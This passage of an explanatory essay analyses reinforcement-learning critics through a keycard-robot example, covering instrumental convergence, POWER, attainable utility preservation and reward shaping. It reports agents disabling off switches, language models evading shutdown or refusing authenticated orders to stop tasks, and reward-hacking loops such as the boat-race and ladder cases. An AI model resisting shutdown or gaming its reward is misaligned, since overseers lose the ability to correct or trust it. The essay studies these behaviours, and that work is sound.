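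In experiments, the recovery worked better than the theory guaranteed. Letcher and colleagues trained agents in a grid of four rooms, where values for one goal were enough for almost perfect recovery without randomness. Four goals were enough with wind, and 20 were enough with random teleporting. They also trained an agent to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to any of four positions. The agent's action values were rough, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. The researchers have not tested the method on very large finite environments, and it does not cover agents that see only part of the state.

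Even a recovered model of the building would not list the means. The engineer could learn from it that driving at the door without the card fails, but she would still have to pick out the card as something to ask about, then compare states with and without it to work out what depends on it.

She also needs values that the critic has learned. If the robot never reaches the door without the card, a critic with a separate entry for each state keeps its starting estimate for that one. A starting estimate of zero would be correct in the locked building and wrong in the open one, and she could not tell from the estimate whether it was correct. A neural network would produce an estimate for the state, but two networks with the same starting weights and training data would produce the same estimate for both buildings. The robot can get the missing experience if it explores by sometimes trying the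 door without the card.

Values that are learned unevenly cause errors in practice. *World Value Functions* (2022) describes an agent with learned values for reaching each of many goals. The researchers used these values to infer where the agent's actions led, but some of the inferred next states were wrong because the values were not close to optimal for every state and goal. The inference worked once the researchers considered only nearby states. That restriction is sensible in a grid, but it relies on knowledge of the grid that the researchers had to supply.

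Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) address the missing label more directly in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They object that reward decomposition shows how much each reward term contributes to a decision but not which parts of the state affect each component, so they train masks to pick out the parts relevant to each term. For the keycard robot, a mask might pick out whether it is holding the card. But a mask trained only on the usual route would be the same in both buildings, because the training data would be the same.

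### Can't the engineer just look at the map?

The component is named "parcel", the parcels are in the storeroom, and the card opens the storeroom's locked door. Anyone who knows this can see that the card is a means to the parcel, so the point may seem pedantic to some readers.

Suppose two engineers receive the same printout of the critic's components, one with a plan of the locked building and the other with a plan of the open building. The first concludes that the robot needs the card, the second concludes that it doesn't, and both are right. Their conclusions differ only because their plans differ. The name "parcel" doesn't show whether the robot needs the card, because the designer chose it to describe a reward and it applies equally well in both buildings.

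Even the robot could not choose its actions from state values alone. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains that an agent that has the optimal value of every state still can't reconstruct an optimal policy if it doesn't know how the environment responds to its actions. The robot can't work out how to reach the card cell from the cell's value of 14.5. Action values solve this problem because they rank the robot's options directly. But the engineer wants to know why one of those options leads to more reward, so she still needs the plan.

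Once she has the plan, the components become more useful. In the original locked building, the plan shows that neither reward is reachable without the card. The components show how much reward depends on the card, since from the card cell the parcel is worth 10 and the sample a discounted 4.5.

This is easy in a building with one lock, but much harder when an agent has learned its own way through an environment that nobody has fully mapped. The engineer can read the parcel component just as easily there, but may not know that the card opens anything.

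## Where does the value of resources, access and staying operational appear?

In the locked building, the keycard helps the robot achieve both of its goals, so losing it in the card cell would lower the parcel value by 10 and the sample value by 4.5. The card's value appears only in those two components because the card has no component of its own.

If a means helps to earn every reward term, its value is spread across all the critic's components. For almost any job, the robot needs to be charged, switched on and able to enter the building. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means, such as self-preservation and resources, help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Safety researchers worry about these means because an agent that pursues them might resist shutdown or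 take things that people need.

### What staying on is worth

Suppose the robot now works without end instead of in episodes. On every step it earns 0.6 for parcels and 0.4 for samples, and the discount factor is 0.99. After each step, there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody switches it off for good, and from then on it earns nothing. Its value is the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of still being on afterwards:

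V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V

The first 0.99 is the discount factor and the second is the chance of staying on. Solving for V gives 1 / (1 − 0.9801), or about 50.3. If staying on were certain, the second 0.99 would become 1, and V would rise to 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Each component follows the same equation with its own reward.

| | Parcel component | Sample component | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, with a 1% shutdown risk per step | 30.2 | 20.1 | 50.3 |
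| On, with no shutdown risk | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing a small risk of shutdown would roughly double the robot's total value, but parcels make up 60 per cent of that total with or without the risk. The risk has the same effect as a lower discount factor. A robot with no shutdown risk would therefore have the same components as the robot at risk if its discount factor were 0.9801, or if it kept the original discount factor and earned about half as much per step. Protecting the off switch would be worth about 50 to the robot at risk and nothing to the other two. The engineer could not tell the three robots apart from their components, but she could if she knew the discount factor and had a log of the rewards.

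If the robot could disable its off switch instantly, a reward difference explanation of its choice to do so would list an advantage of 29.8 for parcels and 19.9 for samples. The influence metric of MacGlashan and colleagues would divide the credit in the same proportion, 60 to 40. Both explanations would be accurate, and they would make the robot appear motivated by its deliveries.

### Is a joint rise a signal?

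Removing the shutdown risk roughly doubles both components, and taking away the card reduces both to zero. An engineer might therefore watch for all the components rising together and treat that as a sign of something useful for many goals.

She would get a false alarm on the robot's first step. In the original building, each component rises 11 per cent as the robot moves from the corridor to the card cell, from (9, 4.05) to (10, 4.5). The components rise by the same amount in the open building, where the card is useless, because the robot is one step closer to both rewards. When nothing happens by chance, every step without a reward multiplies every component by 1/γ. Picking up the card adds no further increase, because the robot was certain to find it and the corridor's values already reflect that.

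Finding the card does cause an extra rise if the robot wasn't certain to find it. If the card is in its cell only half the time, the components rise from (4.5, 2.025) in the corridor to (10, 4.5) when the robot finds it. But good news can cause the same rise without making anything new reachable. Suppose the open building has stock on only half of all days, and a notice in the card cell shows whether today is one of them. Reading the notice on a day with stock also takes the components from (4.5, 2.025) to (10, 4.5).

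The test also misses means that serve only one reward term. If the robot needed a cool box to collect samples, losing the box would change the components in the card cell from (10, 4.5) to (10, 0). The test looks for components that rise or fall together, and here only the sample component would fall.

Penalties cause misses even for the most general means. Suppose the endlessly working robot also has a crash penalty that averages 0.1 per step. Removing the shutdown risk raises the other two components but lowers the crash component from −5.0 to −10, because a robot that stays on longer crashes more times.

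### POWER: averaging over many rewards

Two or three reward terms are a small sample of the goals that a means might serve. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, average over a whole distribution of reward functions instead. They define the POWER of a state as

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function drawn from the distribution, V* is the highest value any policy can achieve under R, and E is the average over the draws. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. The definition assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and an agent that sees the full state and follows an optimal policy for each reward function.

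Suppose each place in the keycard building has a random reward between 0 and 1, which the robot receives for every step it spends there, and the robot may stay anywhere. With γ close to 1, its best policy is to go to the reachable place with the highest reward and stay there. The expected maximum of n such rewards is n/(n + 1). In the card cell with the card, the robot can choose among four places, so its POWER is 4/5. If somebody takes the card away for good, the robot can reach only the corridor and the card cell, and its POWER drops to 2/3. When the robot is off, its POWER is 1/2. In the open building, POWER is 4/5 with or without the card.

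So POWER, unlike the components along the route, distinguishes the two buildings, though the engineer still has to pick out the card herself.

POWER also largely avoids the false alarm caused by being closer to the rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

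The main theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" compare all the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. If one state offers every option that another does, up to a relabeling of states, then at least as many shufflings give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. Under stricter conditions on the environment, actions that keep more options open are optimal for most shufflings. For an agent that maximizes its average reward per step, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid any particular dead end, such as shutdown, if there are several other places to settle. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

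High POWER does not by itself make an action optimal. In a small counterexample with random rewards, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability 1/3.

### Why a split critic cannot supply POWER

A split critic has only the few reward terms that its designer chose. In the keycard building, both terms reward things behind the same locked door, so anything that opens the door looks universally useful, even though it might be useless for most other goals.

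Adding more terms would not solve this, because all the components describe the same policy, whereas POWER assumes a new optimal policy for each reward function. Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER for imperfect agents. In that version, an agent that follows the same policy for every reward function gets only the average reward, which is 1/2 in the example above.

Suppose the engineer adds a thousand random reward terms to the robot's critic, with weights of zero so they don't affect its behavior. If she scales these components as in the POWER formula, their average will be about 1/2 in every state, with or without the card and even when the robot is off. The robot's policy never uses the card to pursue these rewards. The parcel and sample components drop to zero at shutdown, but only because the designer gave the robot no reward for being off.

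### Attainable utility preservation

The ability to pursue many rewards can also be part of an agent's training. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, which discourages an agent from changing what it could achieve. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random, and the agent learns the optimal action value Qᵢ for each. The penalty for an action a compares it with doing nothing, written ∅:

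PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The agent then maximizes R_AUP instead of the original reward R. λ sets how cautious the agent is, and SCALE stops the size of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the result. The method needs an action that amounts to doing nothing, and this form of SCALE needs positive auxiliary values. The auxiliary set does not have to include the correct reward function.

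The penalty counts gains as well as losses, because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to earn almost every auxiliary reward. In a small grid test, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its off switch. An ordinary Q-learning agent disabled the switch, while the full method left it alone. A variant that penalized only losses also disabled it, because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce any auxiliary value.

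Another variant, which compared actions over a single step, also failed. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent is on, γ is 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it now has a value of 250. Doing nothing has a value of 249, because the optimal policy for that reward would disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the agent would be shut down if it did nothing on both steps. The full version avoids the problem by simulating several steps of inaction. A split critic's values would also reflect the coming shutdown if the agent's actual policy was to leave the switch alone.

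The full method achieved the best outcome in all five test environments. In the environment where the researchers varied the number of random auxiliary rewards, five were enough for the single-step variant to avoid side effects. They took this as evidence that the values of different rewards are correlated. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later tested the method with a single random reward in SafeLife, a set of large environments based on Conway's Game of Life, and it still avoided many side effects.

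These results support treating a joint change in the auxiliary values as a warning sign, but it still produces false alarms. With a low discount factor, the auxiliary values depend heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so the penalty discourages ordinary movement. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal, because doing so ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, just as shutdown does. The penalty is also a single sum, so it doesn't identify what the agent gained or lost. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to scoring functions other than optimal values and adjusts λ during use.

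### How far the theorems reach

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a means can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also objects to counting shuffled rewards, since an agent pursues its own reward, not a shuffled one. The keycard robot is rewarded for parcels and samples, so knowing that most other robots would pursue something else is of little use to its engineer.

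His Dreamland example instead changes the environment by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the logic of the theorems, most reward functions would then favour entering the network. If one replies that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, then one can't infer much about ordinary shutdown from counting states either.

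This is also a problem for POWER as a measure. If the engineer counted ten shelves in the storeroom as separate places, the robot with the card would have 13 places to choose from, and its POWER would rise from 4/5 to 13/14 even though the building had not changed.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover optimal policies, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorems to many other decision procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), instrumental convergence is more likely to predict behavior where agents have a chance of near-absolute power. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that inferring catastrophic resistance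 to shutdown from the usefulness of self-preservation requires substantial further assumptions. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable is an open empirical question.

### Measurements on language models

Calculating an optimal policy for every reward function is feasible in a small grid, but not for a language model that browses the web. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measure how much an observer who knows an agent's present state can learn about its future states from its actions. They use the agent's own policy and no rewards. In small text games, their estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the exact values. The measure also correlates with task performance, and they propose it as a proxy for general capability, so it is weak evidence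 of an agent's goals. The keycard robot would score zero everywhere because its state already determines its action, so observing the action adds no information.

Other researchers look for the pursuit of general means in what models write and do. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 76 test tasks to copies of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think from successive stages of its training. A judge model checked the answers for signs such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behavior. It found them in 25.0 per cent of answers after the model had learned from example answers, and in 38.2 per cent after training on preferences. During reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, the rate peaked at 46.1 per cent and then fell to 11.8 per cent in the final version. The rate for a larger model also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 per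 cent.

This is evidence against a steady rise in such behavior during reinforcement learning, at least for one model family. But two judge models agreed on only 68.75 per cent of the answers on average, and on 55.26 per cent at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues add that a positive score doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested the actions of seven leading models of the time by giving them control of a Linux computer and 2,800 administration tasks in total. A judge model flagged 51 cases of power-seeking, defined as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task required. Human reviewers confirmed 40. The corrected rates ranged from 0 to 5.56 per cent per model, and the highest included cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had hallucinated tasks. Before correction, average scores were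 0.87 per cent for acquiring resources and 0.34 per cent for self-preservation. When the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, the judge flagged all 40 runs.

The rates are low partly because they exclude refusals to abandon a task, which Azarm and colleagues recorded separately as resistance to goal modification. GPT-5.2 refused an authenticated order to abandon its task in about 40 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of such orders as suspected social engineering. Azarm and colleagues also warn that their tasks may have been too short for instrumental convergence to emerge.

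In some runs, the researchers threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to repair earlier tasks when its pass rate was below the threshold. The repairs were useful anyway, so they did not by themselves show that the model was trying to preserve itself. The model mentioned getting above 70 per cent in its written reasoning, and it went back much more often when the researchers had made the threat.

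## What happens when a reward term pays for a means directly?

So far, the keycard robot has earned nothing for the card itself. If it starts by moving at random, it may need many runs before it happens to take the card through the door and earn its first reward. To speed up learning, its designer could add a bonus of 4 for picking up the card. Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has relied on simple, direct shaping terms, which don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

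The split critic now has a third component, called "card". From that name, the engineer can learn only that the reward includes a bonus for the card, not whether the card is a means to another goal. If the designer had added the same bonus in the open building, where the card is useless, the component would have had the same name and the same values.

Those values don't measure the card's usefulness either. The bonus arrives on the step into the card cell, so the card component is 4 in the corridor and 0 once the robot has the card. The 14.5 that the robot would lose without the card is still in the parcel and sample components.

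### Bonuses that an agent can collect again

Suppose the robot receives the bonus every time it enters the card cell. It could then drive back to the corridor and return for another 4, over and over. From the card cell, the value of doing this forever is

V = 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × V

which gives 3.6 / 0.19, or about 18.9. Driving on to the storeroom and the lab is worth only 14.5, so the best policy is now to shuttle back and forth and never deliver a parcel. Any bonus above about 3.06 would have this effect.

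Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it turned back, so it kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. Marklund and colleagues recount a better-known case, in which the agent in a boat-racing game earned rewards for hitting targets along the course and learned to circle through the same targets without finishing the lap.

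### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to reward progress without creating such loops. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this term to the reward for each step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by entering a state with a high potential and loses by leaving it, and over a whole run these gains and losses cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the Φ(s₁) terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which the agent's actions cannot change.

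Shaping therefore lowers the value of each state by exactly its potential:

V_shaped(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

This holds for any policy, so their ranking stays the same and the optimal ones remain optimal. Ng and colleagues also show that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment.

In the keycard example, suppose the card cell has a potential of 4 and every other cell has a potential of 0. The step from the corridor to the card cell gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6, and the step from the card cell into the storeroom gives 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4. The shaping component is therefore −4 in the card cell and 3.6 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0 in the corridor.

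| | Corridor | Card cell | Storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value without shaping | 13.05 | 14.5 | 5 |
| Card component, bonus of 4 paid once | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaping component, potential of 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Total value with the potential | 13.05 | 10.5 | 5 |

The robot takes the same route in every row. Shuttling no longer gains reward, because each return to the corridor subtracts 4 and each re-entry adds only 3.6. But an engineer who saw −4 next to the word "card" might conclude that the card was a nuisance, even though the designer chose the potential because the card was useful.

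The designer could make the printout even less informative. Klassen notes that a potential equal to each state's optimal value makes the shaped value zero everywhere. In the keycard building, potentials of 13.05, 14.5 and 5 would do this without changing the robot's route. The designer could also add the shaping rewards to the parcel term instead of keeping them in a separate term. With the original potential of 4, the parcel component in the card cell would then fall from 10 to 6. The components can therefore change with how she writes the reward while the robot behaves the same way.

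Comparing actions removes this ambiguity. With potential-based shaping, every action in a state has the same shaping component, −Φ(s), so it cancels in a reward difference explanation and has no influence as MacGlashan and colleagues define it. The shaping terms that dominated choices in Lunar Lander must therefore have had a different form or been estimated inaccurately.

Potentials can also reward a series of subgoals. In one of the grid worlds that Klassen presents from the 1999 paper, an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is

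Φ(s) = −[(5 − n − 0.5) / 5] × t

where n is the number of subgoals the agent has completed and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. Every flag raises the potential by t/5. The task has no discounting, so the agent receives that amount for each flag, although the flags are only means. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the theory to rewards with a separate entry for each objective.

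### Conflating reward and value

Designers do not always use potentials, and many agents learn from a reward function that nobody wrote by hand. Marklund and colleagues study what happens when such a reward function, which they call a proxy, gives some direct reward to states that are valuable only as means. They judge a policy by its average true reward per step over an endless run. The relative value V*(s) is the expected total by which rewards from s onward exceed the best possible average if the agent acts optimally.

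A proxy r̂ conflates the true reward r with value if, for some c > 0, some constant k and some β between 0 (exclusive) and 1,

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + βV*

The number β is the degree of conflation. When β = 1, the proxy equals value, up to scale and a constant. The constants c and k allow for rescaling the reward function or adding the same amount to every state, neither of which changes which policies are best.

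The paper's example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. On each step that it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental state, where the reward is −1. There it can stay or move to the terminal state, which gives a large reward M and then returns it to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move takes about 102 steps per round trip, 100 of them in the common state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 on each trip, so its average reward is 19/102, or about 0.186, which is the best possible. The worst possible average is −1, which an agent gets by staying in the instrumental state forever.

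Now suppose the proxy differs from the true reward only in the instrumental state, where it gives 1 instead of −1.

| | Common | Instrumental | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value, measured from the common state | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 20 |

An agent that keeps moving earns an average proxy reward of 21/102, or about 0.206, per step. An agent that stays in the instrumental state earns a proxy reward of 1 per step, so staying is optimal for the proxy, even though the true reward is −1 per step. This proxy has a degree of conflation of only about 0.10. Staying is optimal for the proxy once the proxy reward in the instrumental state exceeds about 0.198, where the degree of conflation is about 0.06.

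Theorem 1 generalizes the result within this example. For any minimum degree of conflation β, however slight, the proxy's optimal policy earns −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof uses the conditions ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². For β = 0.10, M would have to exceed 900, so the result for M = 20 comes from comparing the two policies directly.

Potential-based shaping would not cause this failure, because it rewards the agent for the change in potential when it reaches a valuable state, not for every step it spends there, as the conflated proxy does. Without discounting, an agent that stays where it is receives Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0 in extra reward, so staying in the instrumental state still earns −1.

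### How human choices turn value into reward

Designers often train a reward model, a network that predicts reward, on people's choices between short clips of behavior. The standard method assumes that people choose according to the rewards inside each clip. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, shows the weakness of this assumption with the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure. If neither of two clips shows the robot reaching it, the standard model predicts that people will be indifferent, but they are likely to prefer the clip in which the robot moves closer.

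Marklund and colleagues model such people as adding up the rewards in a clip and then adding the value of its final state. Theorem 2 covers comparisons between single steps from the same starting state, with unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states. Since both clips start in the same state, the person's choice depends only on the values of their final states. The standard method treats that value as reward, so the learned reward function equals value plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

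In the keycard building, a person might compare a clip of the robot entering the card cell with one of it waiting in the corridor. She would choose the first because the card helps the robot reach the parcel, and the reward model would learn to give reward for being in the card cell.

Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example. If people's values are the optimal ones, the best policy for the learned reward earns −1 whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²). For ε = 0.01, this threshold is about 1.01. With M = 20, the learned reward is 18.6 higher in the instrumental state than in the common state. That gap is nearly as large as the terminal state's, and the agent can collect the instrumental state's reward on every step. When clips are longer, they contain more actual reward, so the method learns a mixture of reward and value instead.

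One proposed remedy is to fit the reward function and the value function together, using a model of choice that includes both. That could separate what people want from what they expect to lead to it. Marklund and colleagues doubt that the separation will be perfect, and in their example even a small error leads to poor performance on the true reward.

The paper identifies two properties that make an environment vulnerable: the agent cannot often visit the states with high reward, and it can often visit other states that have high value but a reward well below average. The building where the robot shuttled for bonuses is similar, since reaching the lab ends the episode but the robot can enter the card cell any number of times.

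The same mechanism could make an agent avoid shutdown. If its designers want it to shut down, but the proxy also rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent may do best by staying on and repeating those steps. This differs from the standard argument, in which the agent stays on because doing so helps it reach some other goal.

Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

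### The ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*

Marklund and colleagues' main real example comes from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. They report that an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. They attribute this to conflation, because the top of the ladder has high value and is easy to revisit, while completing the level ends the game.

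For the experiment, reported in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games without access to the score. Their reward model learned from expert demonstrations and from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program replaced the human annotator and chose the clip with the higher game score.

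Ibarz and colleagues normally kept updating the reward model while the agent trained. Separately, they froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Hero* and *Private Eye*, the new agents exploited loopholes in the frozen model, and the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. They found persistent exploitation only with frozen models. With continued feedback, the annotator could mark down the unwanted behavior as soon as it became common.

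The frozen models, however, seem to have come from runs with the simulated annotator, which compared scores regardless of what a ladder might lead to. If so, Theorem 2 does not describe how the ladder acquired its reward. Ibarz and colleagues attribute such loopholes partly to imprecise timing, since the learned rewards matched the true ones less closely over short intervals. A comparison of whole clips does not show which moment earned the points, so a model can assign some of the reward too early. The agent is still rewarded for a means, but that reward need not come from anyone's beliefs about how to win.

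Their experiments with human annotators match the theory more closely. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the annotators prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, and the reward model learned the same priority. Dropping the ball was then sometimes worthwhile for the agent, because it got an easy hit after the restart. The annotators, who were contractors, rewarded the means even though they had been told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip.

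### Paying language models for reasoning steps

Researchers now reward intermediate progress in language models too. A process reward model scores each step of a model's reasoning, whereas an outcome reward depends only on the final answer. A correct step is normally a means to a correct answer, so training on step scores rewards means by design.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes two ways models exploited such rewards. When the reward included the share of steps marked correct, models split simple operations into many tiny steps to raise that share. When the reward was instead divided by the number of steps, they put the entire solution into one step and received the full reward.

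In experiments by Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, two existing kinds of process reward model led to long, repetitive answers. The reward rose quickly while accuracy on mathematics problems fell. The researchers then built a process reward from a potential. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t is wrong if all earlier steps were right. The estimated probability that the reasoning is still correct after t steps is

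S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The potential is log S(t), so with no discounting, the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). This is never above zero, so the model cannot raise its total by adding steps. Training with this reward alone gave 77.8 per cent accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 71.6 and 72.0 per cent for the two older kinds of process reward model. On the 2024 problems of the AIME mathematics competition, the figures were 43.3, 10.0 and 13.3 per cent.

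The 1999 guarantee does not fully apply here because it assumes that the true reward is still present and that the potential is zero at the end. In these runs, nobody checked the final answers, and the step rewards added up to log S(T), where T is the last step. The language model was therefore maximizing the reward model's estimate that its answer was correct, and that estimate could be wrong.

### A fault in the reward or in the agent?

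A robot that keeps fetching cards for a bonus is doing what it is rewarded for. If an end is anything rewarded directly, the card has become an end, even though the designer meant it as a means. The critic may predict future reward exactly, and better training would make the robot repeat this behavior more reliably.

A robot could also keep fetching cards when the reward has no card term. The fault would then be in what the robot had learned, such as value estimates left over from a building with locks. The two robots might behave identically, but the designer would have to fix the first by rewriting its reward and retraining it, whereas the second robot's reward is already correct.

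Even in games, it takes some work to tell whether the reward or the agent is at fault. Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of poor performance with human annotators. The first three are faults in the reward. The reward model may fail to fit the annotators' choices, the annotators may make mistakes, or they may want something other than a high score. The fourth is a fault in the agent, which may fail to maximize the learned reward. When the predicted reward rises as the score falls, as it did with the frozen models, the agent is maximizing its reward successfully and the reward is wrong.

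Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent makes the same updates whether it receives potential-based shaping rewards or starts with its action values raised by the potential. The keycard robot could therefore learn in the same way from a shaping term with a potential of 4 in the card cell or from an initial estimate 4 points higher there. Its critic would have a shaping component only in the first case, because in the second case nothing in the reward refers to the card.

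Even a fault in the reward may have no component of its own. The designer's hand-written bonus was a separate term, so the split critic could track it separately. A learned reward model like the one in the Atari experiments gives a single number for each observation, so a split critic would have only one component for it. That component would add together rewards for the ladder and rewards for the key. To find out whether the model rewards standing on the ladder, the engineer would have to query the reward model about that position instead of using the critic.

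## Does a means that has become an end stay hidden inside each component?

In a variation of the example, the keycard robot has its original reward again, which gives nothing for the card. A locksmith changes the storeroom lock, but the robot keeps fetching the card even though it no longer opens anything. The card has become a terminalized means, and the engineer wants to know whether she could have seen this in the components.

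Her problem contains three separate questions:

- Which reward trained the value of holding the card?
- Does that value still depend on the card opening the door?
- Does the robot act on the value once the card opens nothing?

She can learn from the components which reward trained the value. In the card cell, 10 came from parcels and 4.5 from samples, apart from any remaining effect of the critic's initial estimates. She can't learn anything from them about the door or about what the robot will do later. A robot that would give up on the card after a few failed attempts could have the same components as one that would keep fetching it for years.

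To learn more, she has to change either what gets rewarded or what the card opens, and see whether the value changes too.

### If parcels stop counting

Suppose the company stops shipping parcels and the designer sets the parcel weight to 0. The card cell's total value falls from 14.5 to 0 × 10 + 1 × 4.5 = 4.5, and the corridor's total falls from 13.05 to 4.05, without the robot having to drive anywhere. An ordinary critic stores only the total, so its estimate for the card cell would stay at 14.5 until the robot had made enough runs without a parcel reward to bring it down.

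So the split critic's totals update immediately when the ends change. The new totals are also correct, because the usual route is still the best way to collect a sample.

Whether the robot's behavior changes too depends on how it chooses actions. If it adds up the weighted components for each action and takes the highest total, its behavior changes as soon as the weights do. In an actor–critic robot, new weights in the critic don't alter the actor's policy. If the designer set both weights to zero, the critic would assign no value to the card, but the actor would still fetch it. More training might not change this, because when every reward and value is zero, the temporal-difference error is also zero and the actor gets no learning signal.

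### If the card stops opening the door

If the lock changes but the weights stay the same, the card cell's correct components drop from (10, 4.5) to (0, 0), because the robot can no longer reach either reward. If the designer has frozen the critic, so it no longer learns, its components stay at (10, 4.5). The engineer still reads 10 under "parcel", as she did when the card worked.

A critic that keeps learning corrects itself, but slowly. If each failed attempt at the door ends the run and the step size is 0.1, every failure removes a tenth of the card cell's current estimate. After ten failures, the parcel component falls from 10 to 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5.

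| Failed runs since the lock changed | Parcel component, card cell | Parcel component, corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

Bootstrapping makes the corridor's estimate lag behind. If a failed attempt left the robot in the card cell, able to try again, the correction there would be far slower. Each failure would pull the estimate towards 0.9 times its own value, lowering it by only 1 per cent, so it would take about 105 failed attempts to fall to 3.5.

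Both components shrink in proportion, so parcels make up 69 per cent of the total value throughout the decline, as they did when the card worked. The split therefore doesn't show that the card has stopped working. The engineer would see the same decline if the lock still worked but the storeroom and lab had run out of stock.

The stale value can also change what the robot does. Suppose the robot has already learned that a hatch in the corridor hands out a smaller parcel, worth 7, and ends the run. While the card worked, the robot was right to ignore the hatch, because the route through the card cell was worth 13.05. After the lock changes, a robot that picks the option with the higher total value makes 16 fruitless trips before its estimate for the card route drops below 7. If the critic is frozen, the estimate never drops, so the robot never uses the hatch.

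A replay buffer can slow the correction further because it still holds many transitions from before the lock changed, in which the robot drove from the card cell into the storeroom and collected a reward of 10. Whenever the critic trains on one of these, its estimate moves back up.

### The same tests in animals and people

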